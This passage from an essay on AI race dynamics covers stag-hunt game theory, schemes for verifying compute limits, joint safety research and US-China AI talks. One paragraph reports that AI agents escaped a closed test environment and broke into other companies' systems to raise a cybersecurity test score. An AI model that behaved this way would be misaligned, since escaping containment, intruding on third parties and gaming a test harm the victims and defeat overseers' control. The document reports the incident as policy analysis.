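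If Ann is sure that Bob will pause, p is 1 and she should pause too when q is at least W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure, when disaster is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent when disaster is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. A reader of the post objected that winning might be worth much more to leaders who hoped superintelligence would greatly extend their own lives, and this would raise the threshold.

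The post concludes that an agreement is feasible whenever the game is a stag hunt, but the same inequality shows how much confidence an agreement would need. These are the figures when disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good:

| Chance of disaster (q) | How sure Ann must be that Bob will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

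Just above the threshold, almost any doubt that Bob will cooperate makes racing the better choice. So even if an argument convinces both governments that they are in a stag hunt, they may still race because each doubts the other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states mainly want to survive. The paper argues that a rival who believed this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain enough power to threaten democracy at home. The paper calls the result a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag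 hunt, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

Their argument is strongest against people who expect AGI to give one side a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive has less reason to fear defeat or a pre-emptive war. But they should also expect the rivalry to continue after AGI arrives, in which case ordinary reciprocity has a better chance of working.

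Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous shared disaster would not deter racing. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy its system if a player waits. Since both players suffer equally from a disaster whoever causes it, the risk cancels out and the decision depends only on the prize. This is the case where p is 0 in the inequality above, so Ann should race however large D is.

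Tan and the RAND team therefore agree on the best reply to a rival who is certain to race, but disagree about whether that certainty is justified. Tan's assumption also leaves out some ways waiting could reduce the danger. For example, Bob might take more care if no one were close behind him, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan suggests making developers liable for disasters or having the winner share the prize, because either would give a player a reason to wait even without trusting the rival.

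The game may also look different to each side. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries of unequal strength, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

| Situation | Best choices |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because catastrophe would be too costly |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
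| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |
| Subversion | The stronger country pauses and the weaker one races |

Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level. Reassurance alone would not prevent subversion, because the weaker country would race even if it were certain that the stronger one had paused. Shared technology, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, might give the weaker country a reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues also find that countries have more reason to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage or when they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

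Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies can race even when racing isn't good for them. We therefore can't infer from the speed of development which game they are in. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would race, but so would developers in a stag hunt who distrusted each other or underestimated the danger.

What divides these writers is mainly two factual beliefs: how likely a decisive lead is, and how likely a shared disaster is.

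| | Shared disaster unlikely | Shared disaster likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive lead likely** | A one-round prisoner's dilemma | A stag hunt, in which each side races if it expects the other to |
| **Decisive lead unlikely** | A repeated game with little reason to slow down | A repeated game in which rivals can hold each other back |

Researchers can gather some evidence about the risk of disaster by testing how well developers control existing systems, although more capable systems may behave differently. A decisive lead is harder to assess in advance. Because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, as Fearon points out, neither the leader nor the laggard can be sure whether one would succeed.

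## Could limits on AI development be checked in time?

Governments can't yet reliably check whether the largest AI projects are obeying limits, but they could probably learn to after a few years of serious work. The checks would also have to work quickly, because catching a violation may achieve little once the forbidden system exists.

An agreement could limit the specialised chips a country owns, the data centres that house them, the training runs that produce new models or the ways people use finished models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it, and the most advanced models need thousands of chips working together. A site that large is hard to hide. It needs a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment, and its chips come from a few suppliers, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

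Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing. The same cluster may train a new model, serve paying customers or analyse intelligence for the army. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because a few researchers can carry a better training method in their heads. Most proposals therefore focus on computing power, or compute.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Suppose an agreement covers training runs above 100 units of compute because a run of that size would produce a dangerous model. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed, a 50-unit run produces the same model and the agreement doesn't cover it. Developers can also get new abilities from an existing model without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Daley thinks training compute is reasonable to monitor for now, but expects any agreement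 would have to change what it monitors as the technology develops.

### A scheme for data centres

The most detailed plan is *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Harack, Trager and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals would still work in bad conditions. They assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

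Under the first assumption, inspectors would have much more to check. A 120-unit run spread evenly over twelve sites uses only 10 units at each, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss it. They would also need records from small data centres, and would have to add up the usage across companies and perhaps countries.

Suppose Bob's government has to show Ann's that its data centres are following the rules. Under the Oxford scheme, equipment in Bob's data centres creates cryptographic commitments to the data they process, including the code and the model. A commitment is a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match the data if Bob altered it. Bob gives Ann the strings and keeps the data.

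Bob later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Neither can read what the other has sent. Computers there confirm that the data matches the strings and test whether it complies with the rules. Ann can keep some of her tests secret so Bob can't prepare for them. Only the results leave the building. Both governments also inspect the hardware in Bob's data centres and monitor it afterwards, because otherwise he could run some of his chips without recording what they did.

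Some leading AI chips can already produce the commitments, using a feature called confidential computing. The alternative is to put new recording devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months, although they say the difficulty, cost and time of large-scale use are still unknown. Adding new features to the AI chips would take several years. It would also be hard to prove that a new chip had no hidden functions, because the known ways of examining its whole structure destroy it.

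Harack and colleagues judged how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If it began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
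| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is an informed forecast, and much of the engineering remains to be done. Harack and colleagues list a plan for the neutral data centre and the design of the network devices among the research still needed. They also make the forecast conditional on political will. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right, even a few years may be too long.

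The scheme also works only where the recording equipment is installed. A secret data centre would produce no commitments, so Ann would have to find it by satellite or through spies. The chance of finding secret sites therefore matters more than the accuracy of the records at declared ones. Exempting gaming chips would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but it would leave some AI work unregulated, because the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

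AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to check because they move around and armies keep their workings secret. Even an inspector with full access might not know what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used neutron detectors. No comparable instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are studying how models reach their outputs, but their methods don't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

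This objection is strongest against agreements about how AI systems behave and weaker against limits on compute, which is a physical quantity that instruments can record. Fujimoto and Benz also stress that AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons need large, costly facilities. Small sites are enough to develop ideas and many smaller models, but the most advanced training runs have so far needed very large ones.

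### What else would the checks reveal?

In theory, the Oxford scheme would remove the trade-off between transparency and security, because Ann would learn only whether Bob had complied. But her inspectors would still have to examine his hardware and might notice security weaknesses. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment.

Daley doubts that even a narrow report would reveal only what it was meant to. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size before it began and let the other side monitor it. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From the answers, the monitor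 could also learn how fast a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

A long series of simple reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its equipment fails. A rival could combine this with power records, satellite images and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

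Daley argues that these fears could reinforce each other. A government that worries about spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes cheating easier to detect, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the science didn't dictate either number. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

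To guard against information leaks, Daley proposes designing the checks so that the inspected side can confirm what each one collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined government. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six limited tasks.

The vicious circle is plausible, but Daley doesn't estimate how much useful information would leak, and small leaks need not prevent a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model. Governments might accept leaks that revealed little beyond what a rival already knew from satellites and spies.

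### Catching a run before it ends

Late detection can still deter cheating in an ordinary repeated game, but not if the cheater could gain a decisive advantage. Ann would then have to stop Bob's training run before it finished. Daley says that a system that detects a run only after developers have trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of discovering a forbidden run on each day it lasts, and that Ann then needs 30 days to confirm the discovery and stop the run.

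| Length of run | Chance of discovery before it ends | Chance of discovery at least 30 days before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 63% | 51% |
| 50 days | 39% | 18% |
| 25 days | 22% | 0% |

If a better algorithm halves the compute needed, Bob can finish in 50 days instead of 100 on the same chips. Ann's chance of stopping him then falls from about one-half to less than one-fifth, even though her inspectors are as good as before. Adding chips would have the same effect, which is a reason to monitor chip stocks as well as training runs.

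Daley therefore wants chips to report on a run while it is under way, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results. The two sides would agree in advance on penalties, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Even these penalties might not deter a government that expected to win outright, and Daley accepts that such a government would have little reason to join.

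How quickly the Oxford scheme could produce results depends on when the data reaches the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues expect some governments to want a delay between an activity and its inspection to protect their secrets. A delay of several months might be acceptable for a limit on how people use existing models, but a whole training run could finish in that time.

### What could rivals share first?

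Rivals could begin with joint research that gives away little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint research. It could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose other secrets, or let someone do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They judge two areas relatively safe. One is research on verification, because a method for confirming how much compute a run used probably won't help anyone build a better model. The other is shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents, which mostly record what both sides already know.

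Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models are riskier. Computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous systems. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon may require discussing sensitive facts about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues still don't think rivals should avoid these areas altogether.

A government that helped with verification research could hide a back door in the software and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, although a government might keep the most useful flaws it finds secret.

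The Cold War offers precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. Later, the two governments tested nuclear verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment.

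These steps are not costly signals like the first round in Kydd's model, because joint research on verification requires so little of a government that one planning to cheat might take part too. The main benefit of the research is that both sides would have instruments already tested if they later wanted an agreement. For nuclear tests, scientists from many countries worked for two decades on the methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI researchers to work in much shorter cycles, starting with unofficial exercises that measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how fast it gives warning.

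Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding limits on military AI. They point to confidence-building measures, under which governments tell each other about their military research without agreeing to restrict it. Because each government chooses what to disclose, these measures need not expose much, but they may also give no warning of a project that a government wants to hide.

### Rules inside one country

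Unlike rival states, companies in the same country are subject to a government that can make rules and punish anyone who breaks them. A law that slows every company equally can therefore get them out of a prisoner's dilemma even if they don't trust one another.

AI workers began asking for this kind of help in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after the incident. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reported on 2 August that 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's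 chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They were asking for the kind of preparation that Harack and colleagues had recommended a year earlier.

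Amodei has since proposed rules for American companies. In June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he set out five kinds of regulation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). He calls for outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

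These rules would handle the timing problem better than any current proposal for states. An evaluator inside a company can watch a training run as it happens, and the wait would give the government time to act before the next step. Evaluators would learn trade secrets, but a company can sue someone who leaks them, while a government has no court to turn to if a rival steals its military secrets.

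Critics object that the rules would mainly help the companies that wrote them. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who would benefit most. In September, Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) had argued that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

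Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also doubts that the industry can police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He worries partly that the rules would be too weak. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

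The charge of capture fits some proposals better than others. Required tests cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they may protect big ones from competition. A compulsory wait is more even-handed, since every company that builds a strong enough model would wait equally long, but it would tend to keep companies in their current order, which favors whoever is ahead. Karpf's objection is easier to answer, because Congress could attach penalties to the rules and let a public agency choose the testers.

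American law can't make Chinese companies wait. A rule that stopped only American companies for 60 to 90 days would give their Chinese rivals that much extra time, so the race between the countries would remain a reason to oppose the rule.

### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

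Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe, as long as it avoids detailed tests for weapons. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

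At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

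The incident channel is a small step that rivals can take even if they distrust each other. A government risks little by joining, so membership alone is weak evidence of good intentions. An actual alert would be more convincing, because the government that sent it would be admitting that it had lost control of something, and might reveal a weakness. Silence could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that a government was hiding an accident.

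Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, one that kept quiet about an accident could claim that it had never been obliged to report it.
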